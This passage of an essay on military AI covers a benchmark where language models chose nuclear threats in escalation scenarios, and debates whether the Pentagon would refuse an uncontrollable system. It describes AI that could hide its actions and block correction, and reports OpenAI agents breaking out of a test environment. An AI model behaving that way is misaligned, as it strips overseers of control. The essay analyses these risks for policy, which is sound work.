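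The benchmark by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a different method and produced much less aggressive answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models each answered thousands of versions of them five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

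Part of the gap arises because each game involves many decisions. Games in Payne's study lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the models' reactions to each other and from the way Payne set up the contest.

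The benchmark's most useful finding for a commander may be that the models were inconsistent. When the same escalation question was asked five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival made three of them more likely to choose such options. An officer who got one sensible answer would know little about what the model would advise an hour later. A military that valued reliability as much as Horowitz describes would keep such models well away from nuclear decisions.

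### From fallible systems to uncontrollable ones

The systems that armed forces use today are dangerous mostly because they make mistakes. Maven may have proposed a school as a target, but nobody suggests that it was pursuing its own aims or would have resisted an order to stop. A system that could escape control would be dangerous even if it worked extremely well, because it could hide its actions and prevent people from correcting it.

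The restraint argument concerns only systems that could ruin the state that owns them. The victims at Minab were Iranian, and the strike did not threaten the American state, so the Iran war can't refute the argument. The January memorandum can't refute it either, unless Hegseth meant "imperfect alignment" to include disasters that could ruin the United States.

His words should still make us think restraint a little less likely. For example, with invented numbers, someone might start by seeing a 50 per cent chance that the Pentagon would hold back from an uncontrollable system. They might also think that a Pentagon that would hold back had a 60 per cent chance of issuing such a memorandum, because it wanted better ordinary software, and that one that would not hold back had a 90 per cent chance. After reading the memorandum, they should lower the chance of restraint to 40 per cent. The real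 evidence is similarly modest, because both kinds of military would be in a hurry to adopt useful tools.

A department's habits and procedures are more likely than its intentions to determine how it handles a dangerous model. If it installs every new model within a month, waives tests that slow it down and drops suppliers who object, it will treat a dangerous model the same way unless someone recognises the danger. No one may recognise it, because models improve a little at a time. OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test environment by July 2026 without anyone calling them superintelligent. The Pentagon could therefore deploy a system that it would have refused if someone had presented the choice plainly.

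Companies, meanwhile, make the decisions about training. Military conduct is therefore evidence mainly about deployment and delegation, and so far it has included rapid adoption of AI for targeting and firm promises about nuclear launch. It provides very little evidence about whether a government would stop a company from training an AI system.

The most informative event would be the Pentagon or the PLA turning down a model plainly more capable than its existing ones because testers could not show that it would stay under control. That would be real evidence for the restraint argument, but neither has publicly done so. NSPM-11's requirement that military AI be controllable gives American testers the authority to refuse a model, and the 30-day rule gives them about a month to decide.
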